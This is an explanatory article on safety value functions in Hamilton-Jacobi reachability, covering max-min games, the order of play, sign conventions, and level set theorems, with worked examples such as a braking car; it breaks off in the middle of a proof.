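# Safety value functions: how a max-min game over a margin function identifies the states from which failure can be avoided

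## What does a safety value function measure?

In control theory, a safety value function gives each state of a system a number, which is the smallest safety margin the system will reach from that state onwards under the best possible control and the worst disturbances within stated limits. If the number is positive, the system can avoid failure, but if it is negative, a bad enough run of disturbances will cause failure whatever the controller does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers use these functions to work out which situations an aircraft, a car or a robot must avoid, and Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed extending them to chatbots.

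The mathematics comes from the study of pursuit. Rufus Isaacs began it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with military clients, and coined the term *differential game* for a contest in which players steer one moving system, usually with opposing goals. In the preface to his 1965 book, reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs remarked that control theory was largely the special case of a differential game with one player, and that adding an opponent turns a control problem into a game. Safety value functions add an imaginary opponent that controls everything the controller cannot. The field is now called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the equations that its practitioners solve.

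### Failed states and doomed states

The *state* of a system, written x, is the list of quantities that determine how it can go on from here. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The simulated four-legged robot of Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, needs 36 numbers. The *control* u is the input that the controller chooses, such as braking or steering. The *disturbance* w is the input that it does not choose. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give wind and actuation error as the classical examples, and for a robot arm serving a fried egg they add the mass of the egg and the oil on the spatula. The *dynamics* f turn all this into the next state:

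xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

In continuous time, a differential equation replaces this rule. A *policy* maps the current state to an action. The controller has a policy π, and for the analysis we assume the disturbance also has a policy, σ.

The game gives the wind a policy to represent the worst sequence of gusts within the assumed bounds, since a controller that avoids failure under that sequence also avoids it under the others. The same treatment covers a real adversary or an error in the model, but it can be too pessimistic. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that treating an unknown parameter as the opponent lets its value change from moment to moment, even if the parameter is really a constant, such as a mass. Any guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed bounds.

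The *failure set* contains the states that the designer considers unacceptable in themselves. For two aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues include every state in which the horizontal separation is less than the five miles that the US aviation regulator requires. Choosing this set is a judgement about the application, and the mathematics works for almost any shape.

A *doomed* state lies outside the failure set, but the disturbance can force the system into failure from there. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a car coming up fast on stopped traffic. Accelerating doesn't cause an immediate collision, but it can put the car where braking can no longer prevent one. In the aircraft problem, the doomed region extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. Mitchell and colleagues checked about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland,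 California, against regions of this kind. The method identified every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

The *safe set* consists of the states from which some control policy keeps the system out of the failure set at all times, despite any disturbance within its bounds.

### From a margin to a value

The *margin function* ℓ measures how far a state is from failure. It is negative on the failure set and positive well away from it. A common choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the failure set for states outside it and minus the distance to the set's boundary for states inside it. The margin describes only the present, so a car 30 metres from a wall has a margin of 30 metres whether it is parked or travelling at 70 kilometres an hour.

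The safety value function V adds the future:

V(x) = max over π, min over σ, min over t ≥ 0, of ℓ(xₜ)

The definition is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed control policy π and disturbance policy σ, a run from x produces a sequence of margins ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x₂), …, and the innermost minimum is the smallest of them. If it is negative, the run entered the failure set at some point. With π still fixed, the minimum over σ is the smallest margin across all disturbance policies, which is the margin that π can guarantee. The maximum over π then gives the largest margin that any control policy can guarantee. Oh and colleagues interpret the result in the same way, as the lowest margin to which the controller can be pushed under the worst-case disturbance.

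A toy vehicle in Seo and Bajcsy's paper illustrates these layers. It drives at a constant 1 metre per second near a forbidden disc with a radius of 0.25 metres, and the disturbance may reverse its steering at any step. Their cost function is positive inside the disc; negating it gives the margin ℓ = p² + q² − 0.25², where p and q are the vehicle's coordinates relative to the disc's centre. From the position shown in the paper, a right turn clears the disc if the steering works. But the minimum over σ includes the case where reversed steering sends the vehicle left into the disc, so the guarantee of "turn right" is negative. Driving straight misses the disc even under the disturbance, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. The maximum over π therefore selects driving straight over turning right, although both avoid the disc when the steering works.

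Because the formula includes the present moment, t = 0, V(x) can never exceed ℓ(x). The difference between them is the margin that the system will lose, or can be made to lose, even under the best control. A doomed state is one where ℓ(x) ≥ 0 but V(x) < 0.

Other papers use variants of this formula. *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety filters meant to work across different robot bodies, leaves out the disturbance and keeps only the best policy and the worst moment. It writes "sup" and "inf" instead of "max" and "min", which allows for a best or worst case that is approached but never reached. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) keeps the disturbance but looks only at the steps up to a final time, the *horizon*. Lengthening the horizon can lower the value but never raise it, because the worst moment is then taken from a larger set of steps. Papers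 also differ on which player commits first, which can change the value in some games.

### Why the worst moment and not the total

Most of control theory and reinforcement learning evaluates a trajectory by adding up costs or rewards. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual payoff of a differential game as a running cost or reward accumulated over time, plus a term for the final state. A sum works for fuel or travel time, but it is wrong for safety because high rewards at other moments can offset a crash.

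Suppose one four-step run has margins of 40, 40, 40 and −1, and another has a margin of 5 at every step. The sums are 119 and 20, so a controller that maximises the sum picks the first run, which ends in a collision. The minima are −1 and 5, so a controller that maximises the minimum picks the second.

Subtracting a large collision penalty from the sum helps, but a long enough stretch of good driving can still outweigh any finite penalty. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish values from needs. Values enter a decision problem as an objective, such as reward accrued over time, and can be traded against each other, while needs enter as constraints that must hold at every moment. Taking the minimum over time treats safety as a need, because nothing that happens after a crash can raise the minimum set by the crash.

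A safety value function must also account for the whole trajectory, not just the final state. Mitchell and colleagues note that if the payoff depended only on the final state, a player could "avoid" the forbidden region by driving through it and out the other side before time runs out. They prevent this by letting the opponent freeze the motion, so that a trajectory that has entered the region never has to leave it. In Bansal and colleagues' usage, the *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the opponent can bring the system into the target exactly at the final time. Safety requires the *backward reachable tube*, which contains the states from which the opponent can do so at some time within the horizon.

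A drawback of using the minimum is that the score depends only on the worst moment. A run whose margin drops to 5 for one second gets the same score as a run that stays at 5 for an hour. Progress towards a destination doesn't count, so a parked car can score very well. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that if people only wanted an AI system to avoid failure, they could simply leave it off.

### A car in front of a wall

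A braking car is simple enough to solve by hand. The car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. The controller can brake at any rate up to a, in metres per second squared. The disturbance, such as a wet road, can cancel up to δ of the braking, with δ smaller than a. The failure set is d < 0, and the margin is the distance, ℓ = d. The wall is modelled as a line across the road that the car can overrun, so the margin can go negative.

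Suppose the controller brakes as hard as it can and the disturbance cancels as much of that braking as it can. The speed then falls at the rate a − δ and reaches zero after v/(a − δ) seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2(a − δ)) metres. The distance to the wall shrinks until the car stops, so the margin is smallest at that moment, when it equals d − v²/(2(a − δ)).

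Neither side can do better by playing differently. If the disturbance cancels less, the car stops sooner and the smallest margin goes up. If the controller brakes later or more gently, the car needs more road and the smallest margin goes down. Hence

V = d − v²/(2(a − δ))

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a = 8. On a dry road δ = 0, the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres, and V = 5. On a wet road with δ = 2, the stopping distance is 400/12, about 33.3 metres, and V is about −3.3. The margin is 30 in both cases, so one cannot tell from the distance alone whether the car can stop in time.

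The value 5 means that the car stops 5 metres before the wall if it brakes as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, it covers that distance in a quarter of a second, so the driver on the dry road can wait that long before braking and still stop at the wall. The value −3.3 means that even with the best possible braking, the car needs 3.3 metres more road than it has. It hits the wall after about 2.3 seconds, still moving at about 6 metres per second.

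The value depends on both the assumed disturbance and the horizon. With d and v as above, it crosses zero when δ is about 1.33, so losing about a sixth of the braking is enough to make a safe state unsafe. As δ approaches a, the stopping distance grows without limit, and if the designer assumes that the road can cancel all of the braking, no moving car is safe at any distance. With a horizon of only one second, the wet-road car has a value of 13, because it is still 13 metres from the wall at its closest. For this state, any horizon under 2.3 seconds gives a positive value.

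### Who wins, and by how much

Isaacs distinguished a *game of kind*, which is only about who wins (for example, whether a car hits a wall), from a *game of degree*, in which the players compete over a quantity. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) describes the game of kind in a pursuit as sorting starting states into capturable and safe ones. The game of degree is then played from the capturable states, typically with the time until capture as the payoff.

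Safety is a game of kind (the system either avoids failure or doesn't), but the method replaces it with a game of degree, whose outcome is a number, because games of degree are easier to compute with. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three steps. The analyst replaces "do not hit the obstacle" with "keep as far from the obstacle as possible", solves an equation for the value V of the new game, and uses V to identify the safe states. The last step relies on a theorem that relates the sign of V to the winner of the original game.

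Time until capture would be a poor measure for this purpose. Mitchell and colleagues object that it is constant outside the capturable region, so it can't distinguish between the states where a controller still has something to decide. The smallest future margin varies both inside and outside that region. It distinguishes a car with 5 metres to spare from one with half a metre, and a car that falls 3 metres short from one that falls 30 metres short.

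Bernhard mentions another way to turn a game of kind into a game of degree: vary the size of the capture set and find when a given state becomes capturable. For the car this gives the same number. With V = 5, the wall could be 5 metres closer and the car would still stop in time, just touching it. How much we can infer from the size of V in general depends on the choice of margin, since a different ℓ for the same failure set gives different magnitudes.

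### Which sign means safe

Papers use different sign conventions, so a reader can easily mistake a safe set for an unsafe one. In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) study a game in which an attacker must reach a target without breaking a constraint and a defender tries to stop it. Low values are good for the attacker, which in many applications is the controller.

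| Work | Functions on the states | Who maximises | Meaning of the value | To make positive mean safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell and colleagues | at most 0 on the unsafe target | the control | at most 0: the disturbance can force failure | no change |
| Fisac and colleagues | l at most 0 on the target to reach; g above 0 where the state breaks a constraint | the defender | at most 0: the attacker reaches the target without first breaking a constraint | with the controller as attacker, reverse the signs of l, g and the value |
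| Bajcsy and Fisac | ℓ below 0 on the failure set | the AI system | below 0: the worst allowable human behaviour forces failure | no change |

From here on, positive means safe, as it does for Bajcsy and Fisac, and the failure set is where ℓ is strictly below zero. Oh and colleagues also use the strict version, while *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* and Hirsch and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as failure. For the car, the two definitions differ on whether stopping with the bumper against the wall is a crash.

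## Does it matter whether the controller or the disturbance moves first?

A state is safe if some control policy π avoids failure against every disturbance σ, so the formula for V takes a maximum over π of a minimum over σ. Swapping the order to a min-max gives a weaker condition, that for every disturbance some policy avoids failure, because the controller can then choose a different policy for each disturbance. A state can meet this weaker condition without being safe.

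A game with a single step shows the disagreement. The control u and the disturbance w are each −1 or +1, the next state is x = u + w, and the margin is ℓ = |x| − 1, so landing closer than 1 to zero is a failure. Only the margin after the step counts. If the controller commits first, the disturbance picks the opposite number and the state lands on 0. If the disturbance commits first, the controller picks the same number and the state lands on 2 or −2. Hence

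max over u, min over w, of ℓ = −1

min over w, max over u, of ℓ = +1

Neither player does worse by moving second. For any control u′ and disturbance w′, the worst margin under u′ is at most the margin of the pair (u′, w′), which is at most the best margin available against w′. Since this holds for every pair, the max-min can't exceed the min-max.

The definition of V puts the maximum over π outermost, so the controller commits to π first and the disturbance then chooses σ based on π. Since π and the current state determine the current control, the disturbance in effect moves second at every step.

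### What each player knows in continuous time

In continuous time the players don't take turns, so the question becomes what information a player may use when it picks its input at time t. Mitchell and colleagues compare four possibilities.

| Play | What the disturbance may use at time t |
| --- | --- |
| Open-loop | nothing the controller does; both players fix their whole input signals in advance |
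| State feedback | the current state |
| Non-anticipative | the current state, and the controller's inputs up to and including time t |
| Anticipative | the controller's whole input signal, future included |

Formally, a non-anticipative strategy δ is a rule that maps a whole control signal to a whole disturbance signal. If two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbance signals δ returns for them must also agree up to time s, so δ can't use a difference between the control signals before it appears. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) counts both state feedback and reactions with a time delay as special cases.

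Open-loop and anticipative play are useful for computing bounds, even though open-loop play is a poor model of a controller that watches its sensors and anticipative play lets the disturbance see the future. In *A General, Open-Loop Formulation for Reach-Avoid Games*, Zhou, Takei and colleagues study an attacker who wants to reach a goal quickly and a defender who wants to intercept. They compute one arrival time if the defender knows the attacker's whole path in advance, and another if the attacker knows the defender's. (They call both games open-loop, although one side is anticipative in the table's terms.) The arrival time under non-anticipative play lies between the two. Where the two bounds are equal, they give that arrival time without a search over the joint positions of both players, which is the step that takes the most computation.

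State feedback is closest to what engineers build, but it is awkward to define because the resulting motion may not exist. Suppose a policy moves a point left at unit speed whenever x ≥ 0 and right at unit speed whenever x < 0. A point at x = 0 can't stay there, because its velocity there is to the left, and it can't move left, because the velocity everywhere in x < 0 is to the right. The differential equation therefore has no solution starting from x = 0. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) avoids state-feedback strategies for this kind of reason. If one player's input is a function of time and the other's is a non-anticipative response to it, the resulting motion exists and is unique.

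Requiring feedback to be continuous in the state removes the jump but creates another problem. *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) gives an example in the plane, where one coordinate acts as a clock. As it advances, the disturbance grows stronger and the controller weaker. The disturbance must use feedback that is continuous in the state, and from some starting points no such feedback guarantees it a win. The controller can guarantee a win from those points only if it knows the disturbance's future strategy. If the controller has to act on past and present information alone, neither player can guarantee a win from them.

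### Why the disturbance gets to react

Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance use a non-anticipative strategy while the controller picks an input signal. They compute the unsafe set and would rather overestimate than underestimate it, so when the model must favour one player, they favour the one who enlarges that set. They grant that state feedback might describe their systems better, but it is harder to turn into an equation. The value under non-anticipative strategies is never higher than the value under state feedback, so the substitution can't cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe.

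The disturbance's advantage is limited. It can react to the controller's current input, but it must commit to a rule for doing so before the controller chooses a signal, so the controller can work out the disturbance's response to any signal it might choose. Wind doesn't react to steering, so giving it this extra information only makes the analysis more pessimistic.

### Upper and lower values

Giving the reacting strategy to one player or the other produces two values. With the controller maximising, they are

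V⁻(x) = min over δ, max over u(·), of the smallest margin along the run

V⁺(x) = max over α, min over w(·), of the smallest margin along the run

where δ is a non-anticipative strategy for the disturbance, α is one for the controller, and u(·) and w(·) are whole input signals. V⁻ is the *lower value* and V⁺ the *upper value*, and V⁻ ≤ V⁺ everywhere. When they are equal, the game *has a value*. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the lower value.

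The names "upper value" and "lower value" depend on the sign convention. Fisac and colleagues have the attacker minimise and let the defender react, which gives the upper value. If the controller is the attacker and the disturbance is the defender, reversing the signs turns this into the lower value. The disturbance has the advantage under both conventions because it reacts to the controller.

In the formula for V⁻, the disturbance has the advantage even though the minimum is outside the maximum, because the minimum is taken over rules for responding to the controller. In the one-step game, the minimum was taken over moves, so the disturbance had the advantage when the minimum was inside. That game allows four rules for the disturbance: always −1, always +1, copy the controller, or oppose it. Against any of the first three, the controller can find a move that gives a margin of +1, but against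 "oppose", every move gives −1. The minimum over rules of the maximum over moves is therefore −1, the same as the max-min over moves. The two are equal in general because the disturbance's best rule lists its best reply to each move the controller might make.

This also accounts for a reversal that puzzles readers of the equations. Over a very short time, V changes at the rate p · f(x, u, w), where p is the gradient of V, the list of its slopes in each direction of the state space. The *Hamiltonian* is this rate when both players choose their present inputs as well as they can. For the lower value it is

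H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w)

so the maximum is outside in the Hamiltonian and inside in the value. *Remarks and Errata*, a set of corrections that Margellos and Lygeros issued in 2019 to their own paper on reach-avoid games, explains the same reversal in a footnote. The value's definition optimises over a strategy for one player and a signal for the other, while the Hamiltonian optimises over two plain inputs. Once the strategy is fixed, the opponent effectively plays first and the reacting player fits its input to what it sees, so the reacting player's operator goes on the inside.

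Which player maximises is a separate question from which player moves first, and it is just as easy to get wrong. An explanatory page by the CMU Intent Lab defines the Hamiltonian with the control maximising and the disturbance minimising, then swaps the roles in a two-vehicle example. If positive values mean safe, a controller that followed the example would steer towards a collision.

### When the order makes no difference

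The upper value has the Hamiltonian with the operators the other way round. The *Isaacs condition* requires the two to agree:

max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w) = min over w, max over u, of p · f(x, u, w), for every x and p

Under this condition and standard assumptions on the dynamics, V⁻ = V⁺.

The condition holds automatically when the dynamics are *separable*, meaning that f is a sum of terms none of which contains both u and w. Each player can then optimise its own term regardless of what the other chooses. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) lists the condition as an assumption, although its dynamics, f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d, where d is the disturbance, already guarantee it. The braking car is also separable, because its deceleration is the driver's braking minus the amount the road cancels.

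The condition fails when the control and disturbance inputs are multiplied together. In a continuous-time version of the toy vehicle whose steering the disturbance can reverse, the heading changes at the rate u·w, where the control u is between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w is either −1 or 1. If q is the slope of V in the heading direction, steering contributes q·u·w to the rate at which V changes. A controller that must commit first does best with u = 0, which makes this contribution zero. A controller that knows whether the steering is reversed can always obtain |q|. Driving straight was therefore the safe choice for that vehicle, but a sensor that detected the reversal in time would make turning safe as well.

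But the one-step game has separable dynamics, x = u + w, and its two orders still gave −1 and +1. This is possible because the Isaacs condition concerns continuous time, in which each move is tiny. We can see the effect of smaller moves by starting at zero, splitting the step into N smaller ones that each move the state by (u + w)/N, and counting only the final margin. If the disturbance moves second, it cancels every step and the margin is −1. If the controller moves second, it can copy the disturbance once and get 2/N away from zero, but from then on the disturbance pushes back towards zero and the controller can only cancel that push. The final margin is then 2/N − 1, so the gap between the two orders is 2/N, which is 2 for a single step, 0.2 for ten steps, and approaches zero as N grows. A digital controller that acts ten times a second moves in discrete steps, so the order can still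 matter slightly even where the Isaacs condition holds.

### A misprint in the quantifiers

The order of play also matters in the definition of the winning set, where reversing it by mistake changes the meaning. Fisac and colleagues define the upper value in their equation (7a) with the supremum over the defender's strategies β outside and the infimum over the attacker's signals a inside. The attacker therefore wins if, for every β, there is an a that succeeds. Their equation (8a), which defines the set of states from which the attacker wins, reverses this order and requires a single a that succeeds against every β.

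The printed version is a much stronger condition, because it requires one control signal that works against every disturbance strategy. Suppose a controller must keep x within 1 of zero for three seconds while ẋ = 2u + w, where the control u and the disturbance w both lie between −1 and 1. The controller can easily do this by correcting any drift, because it can move x twice as fast as the disturbance can. But no signal fixed in advance works, because a steady disturbance of +1 and a steady disturbance of −1 lead to end points 6 apart, and the permitted interval is only 2 wide. The value in (7a) corresponds to "for every β there is an a", and Hirsch and colleagues state the safe set in that order: for every disturbance strategy, some control signal avoids failure.

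### A point that both players can win

The errata of Margellos and Lygeros work through two small games from earlier papers to show how much can depend on which player gets to react to the other. In both, the controller wants to keep the state in a set K forever and the disturbance wants to drive it out. A player's *victory domain* is the set of starting states from which that player has a winning strategy. The errata call the controller Victor, with input v, and the disturbance Ursula, with input u, but this report continues to use u for the controller's input and w for the disturbance's.

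In the game ẋ = u + w, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and K contains only the point 0. If the controller can react to the disturbance, it plays u = −w and the state never moves. If the disturbance can react to the controller, it plays w = u when u ≠ 0 and w = 1 when u = 0. The velocity is then 2u or 1, never zero, so the state can't stay at 0. Whoever sees the other's input wins, so the point 0 seems to belong to both victory domains.

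Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players*, calls the two cases "when Victor has a spy" and "when Ursula has a spy", and removes the overlap with a stricter definition of winning for the disturbance. It must push the state a distance ε beyond K before a time T, with ε and T fixed in advance. The copying strategy can't do this, because the controller can switch between u = 1 and u = −1 every ε/2 seconds, and the state, which moves at speed 2, then never gets further than ε from zero. Cardaliaguet proved that, with this definition, every state in K belongs to exactly one victory domain, given the Isaacs condition and some assumptions on the dynamics (including a convexity condition that comes up again in the next section).

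### A point that feedback cannot hold

The other game gives the disturbance a slight edge. In the errata the dynamics are f = (1 + |x|)u + v and K is the interval from −1 to 1. With the letters exchanged,

ẋ = u + (1 + |x|)w

At x = 0 the players are equally strong. Anywhere else the disturbance is stronger by |x|, so it can push the state outwards at a speed of at least |x|. The distance from zero then grows at least as fast as eᵗ, and a state starting at x = 0.01 leaves K within about 4.6 seconds. The controller might therefore be able to keep the state in K only if it starts at zero and stays there.

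A controller that can respond to w keeps the state at zero by playing u = −w. A feedback policy π(x, t) depends only on the state and the time. If the disturbance knows the policy, then while the state is at zero it can play w = π(0, t), or any nonzero value when π(0, t) = 0. The two inputs then never cancel, so the state leaves zero and the disturbance pushes it out of K. The victory domain is therefore the single point 0 if the controller can respond to w, and empty if it must use a feedback policy.

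The value function doesn't show the difference. Take the margin ℓ = 1 − x². Over a horizon of T seconds the value is 1 − x²e²ᵀ, which equals 1 at x = 0 for every T. The slope p is zero there, so the rate of change p · f is zero for every pair of inputs, and the controller can't use the Hamiltonian to choose among them. It must know w to find the input that works.

Margellos and Lygeros's original paper, *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009), gave the reacting strategy to the controller, so the set they computed can include states from which no feedback policy can win. That error is dangerous, whereas the choice of Mitchell and colleagues errs towards caution. According to the errata, singular points like this one often make up a set of measure zero (such as a single point on a line), so they rarely matter in numerical work.

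The loss can also take arbitrarily long to appear. Suppose the controller uses the feedback policy u = −kx, capped at −1 and 1, and the state starts at zero. The disturbance drives the state out of K fastest by pushing constantly in one direction, which takes k ln k/(k − 1) seconds. That is about 6.9 seconds for k = 1,000 and 13.8 seconds for k = 1,000,000. For any finite horizon, some feedback policy keeps the state in K, but none does so forever. This fits a general result in *Viscosity and minimax solutions for path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations in infinite dimensions* (2025). For a class of finite-horizon games, each player can secure the value with feedback strategies that make no direct use of the opponent's actions.

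## Why does the sign of the value decide safety, and what happens at exactly zero?

The controller can avoid failure if the value is positive, but not if it is negative. Both facts follow from the definition of V in a few lines, but neither proof applies when the value is exactly zero. In that case, whether the controller can avoid failure can depend on details such as whether touching an obstacle counts as hitting it.

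The margin G(π) that policy π guarantees from x is the *infimum* of the margins under π over all disturbance policies and times, meaning the highest number those margins never go below. V(x) is the *supremum* of these guarantees over all policies, meaning the lowest number that no G(π) exceeds. There may be no run under π whose margin ever equals G(π), and no policy whose guarantee equals V(x).

Suppose V(x) > 0.

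1. V(x)/2 is smaller than V(x), so some policy π has G(π) > V(x)/2.
2. Under this π, every margin ℓ(xₜ) is at least G(π), whatever the disturbance does.
3. Every margin is therefore above V(x)/2, which is positive, and the state never enters the failure set.

Now suppose V(x) < 0, and take any policy π.

1. No guarantee exceeds V(x), so G(π) < 0.
2. The margins under π must then go below zero somewhere, or 0 would be a higher number that they never go below. So some disturbance policy σ and some time t give ℓ(xₜ) < 0.
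3. This σ beats π. Since π could have been any policy, no policy is safe.

The steps don't depend on the dynamics, the horizon, or whether a margin of exactly zero counts as failure. They also work for the lower value V⁻, in which the disturbance reacts to the controller. If V⁻ > 0, then for every disturbance strategy some control signal avoids failure. If V⁻ < 0, a single disturbance strategy causes failure under every control signal.

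*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a value function whose sign separates the states that allow a safe continuation from those in which a collision is unavoidable. This is correct for positive and negative values, but a value of exactly zero needs a separate rule.

### A car with nothing to spare

In many systems, such as the braking car, the rule is easy to find. If the car is 25 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and can brake at only 8 metres per second squared in the worst case, it needs all 25 metres to stop, so V = 0. After one second of full braking on the worst road, the car is 9 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second. Its stopping distance is 144/16 = 9 metres, so V is still 0. The car stops after 2.5 seconds, just touching the wall.

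V drops below zero if the driver brakes less than fully on the worst road, and rises above zero if the driver brakes fully and the road is better than the worst case. Isaacs called such a surface *semi-permeable* because each player can stop the state from crossing it in one direction. The boundary of a safe set isn't always smooth enough for Isaacs's method, but Cardaliaguet proved a weaker version of this property that doesn't require smoothness. If the state starts on the boundary, away from the edge of the failure set, and the controller plays a winning strategy, the disturbance can still keep the state arbitrarily close to the boundary for some time.

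For the car, a best way to brake and a worst road both exist, so the safe states are those with V ≥ 0 if failure means ℓ < 0, and those with V > 0 if failure means ℓ ≤ 0. When an optimum doesn't exist, either rule can misclassify states where V = 0.

### When the optimum doesn't exist

Suppose the present margin is 1, the controller picks a number u with 0 < u ≤ 1, and the next margin is −u. Choosing 0.1 gives −0.1, choosing 0.01 gives −0.01, and smaller choices bring the margin arbitrarily close to 0, so the supremum is 0 and V = 0. But failure is certain, because every allowed u makes the next margin negative.

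The opposite can happen over an infinite horizon. Suppose a point moves according to ẋ = −x, with margin ℓ = x and failure defined as x ≤ 0. If it starts at x = 1, its position after t seconds is e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The infimum of the margins is 0, so V = 0 even though the point never fails.

| | Failure is ℓ < 0, safe is V ≥ 0 | Failure is ℓ ≤ 0, safe is V > 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
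| Failure set, if ℓ is continuous | open: leaves out its own boundary | closed: includes its boundary |
| What must exist when V = 0 | a policy that achieves the value | a disturbance and a moment that bring the margin down to 0 |
| Example that breaks it | the choice of u above 0 | the point that drifts towards 0 |

Each convention handles the other one's counterexample correctly.

Adding u = 0 to the controller's options fixes the first example. More generally, in discrete time with a finite horizon, both conventions are exact if the dynamics and the margin are continuous and the input sets are *compact*, which for sets of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded. Each step then takes maxima and minima of continuous functions over compact sets, and these always exist. Over an infinite horizon, V ≥ 0 still works for the strict convention under the same conditions, because from any state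 with V ≥ 0 some control leads only to states with V ≥ 0, and the controller can choose such a control at every step. The non-strict convention can still fail, for example when a point's distance from the failure set halves at every step.

In continuous time, a compact input set doesn't guarantee that a state with value zero is safe, because the controller chooses a whole signal and can switch arbitrarily fast. Let ẋ = u, where u can only be −1 or +1, and let ℓ = −|x|, so that every state except 0 is a failure. Starting from 0, the controller can keep the state within ε of 0 by switching every ε seconds. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, V(0) = 0. But the velocity is never zero, so every control signal makes the state leave 0 immediately and fail.

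*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states the theory in a common form, defining failure as ℓ < 0 and inferring from V ≥ 0 that some control signal keeps the system safe. It assumes a compact control set and well-behaved dynamics. The switching example satisfies both assumptions, so the inference also requires a best signal to exist. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) also uses V ≥ 0 over an infinite horizon to define the largest set in which a controller can keep the state forever.

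Wang and colleagues caution that the infinite-horizon value may also be discontinuous. The game at the end of the previous section had the value 1 − x²e²ᵀ over T seconds. As T grows, this stays at 1 for x = 0 and falls without limit for every other x. In the limit, the value jumps from positive at x = 0 to negative everywhere else, so no state has the value zero.

### The level set theorem

The *level set* of a function at zero is the set of points where it equals zero. Theorems that link a value function to the winner of a game are called level set theorems. In July 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a general level set theorem for finite horizons. In the game it covers, the disturbance picks a non-anticipative strategy, and the controller then picks a control signal.

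Instead of a failure set of states, the theorem uses a set F of failed trajectories. For obstacle avoidance, F contains every trajectory that touches the obstacle at some time within the horizon. A function J gives each trajectory a score. It must be bounded and continuous, and it must be at most 0 for the trajectories in F and positive for all others. The smallest margin along the trajectory is such a score if ℓ is bounded and continuous and is at most 0 exactly on the obstacle. The value is

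v(x) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), of J

where δ is the disturbance's strategy, as before. The theorem makes five assumptions.

1. The dynamics f are continuous, and the control and disturbance sets are compact.
2. The speed grows at most in proportion to the distance from the origin: |f(x, u, w)| ≤ K(|x| + 1) for some constant K.
3. Within any bounded region, the difference in velocity between two states under the same inputs is at most a constant times the distance between them.
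4. For each state x and control u, the velocities that the disturbance can produce form a *convex* set, which means that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members.
5. The set F is closed: if a sequence of failed trajectories converges to some trajectory, that trajectory has failed too.

Under these assumptions, the controller wins exactly from the states with v(x) > 0, and the disturbance wins exactly from those with v(x) ≤ 0.

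The first three assumptions are standard, and they ensure that each pair of input signals produces exactly one trajectory. Hirsch and colleagues note that researchers often overlook the last two. Convexity comes for free if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its own set is convex, as when wind within a disc adds to an aircraft's velocity. For the fifth assumption, an obstacle should be a closed set. If the controller must instead reach a target, failure means never entering it, and F is closed if the target is open. (In the paper's formula for reaching a target, a "min" stands where the definition just above it has the correct "max".)

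Over a finite horizon of T seconds, the drifting point's smallest margin is e⁻ᵀ, which is positive, so this example is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem doesn't extend to infinite horizons.

### From better and better strategies to a best one

When v(x) > 0, the easy argument already shows that the controller wins. The case v(x) ≤ 0 is harder because the disturbance needs a single strategy that forces J ≤ 0 against every control signal. The infimum guarantees only a sequence of strategies, such as one that keeps J below 0.1, another that keeps it below 0.01, and so on. This sequence may not have a limit. For example, a sequence of signals that each switch between −1 and +1 faster than the one before doesn't converge to any signal with only those two values.

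Its trajectory does settle, because the rapid pushes cancel out. So Hirsch and colleagues work with *disturbance plans*, which map each control signal to a trajectory, whereas a strategy maps it to a disturbance signal. Their argument builds on a 1967 paper by P. P. Varaiya and has five steps.

1. Fix the starting state and a control signal. The trajectories that the disturbance can produce form a compact set, which here means that every sequence of them has a subsequence converging to another trajectory that the disturbance can produce. This step needs convexity, because the limit may have a velocity halfway between two of the available ones.
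2. A plan chooses one trajectory from each of these compact sets, with one set for each control signal. By Tychonoff's theorem, a product of compact sets is compact however many there are, so the set of all plans is compact.
3. Plans that don't look ahead form a closed subset. If two control signals agree up to time s, every such plan gives them trajectories that agree up to s, and limits of those trajectories agree up to s too. A closed subset of a compact set is compact.
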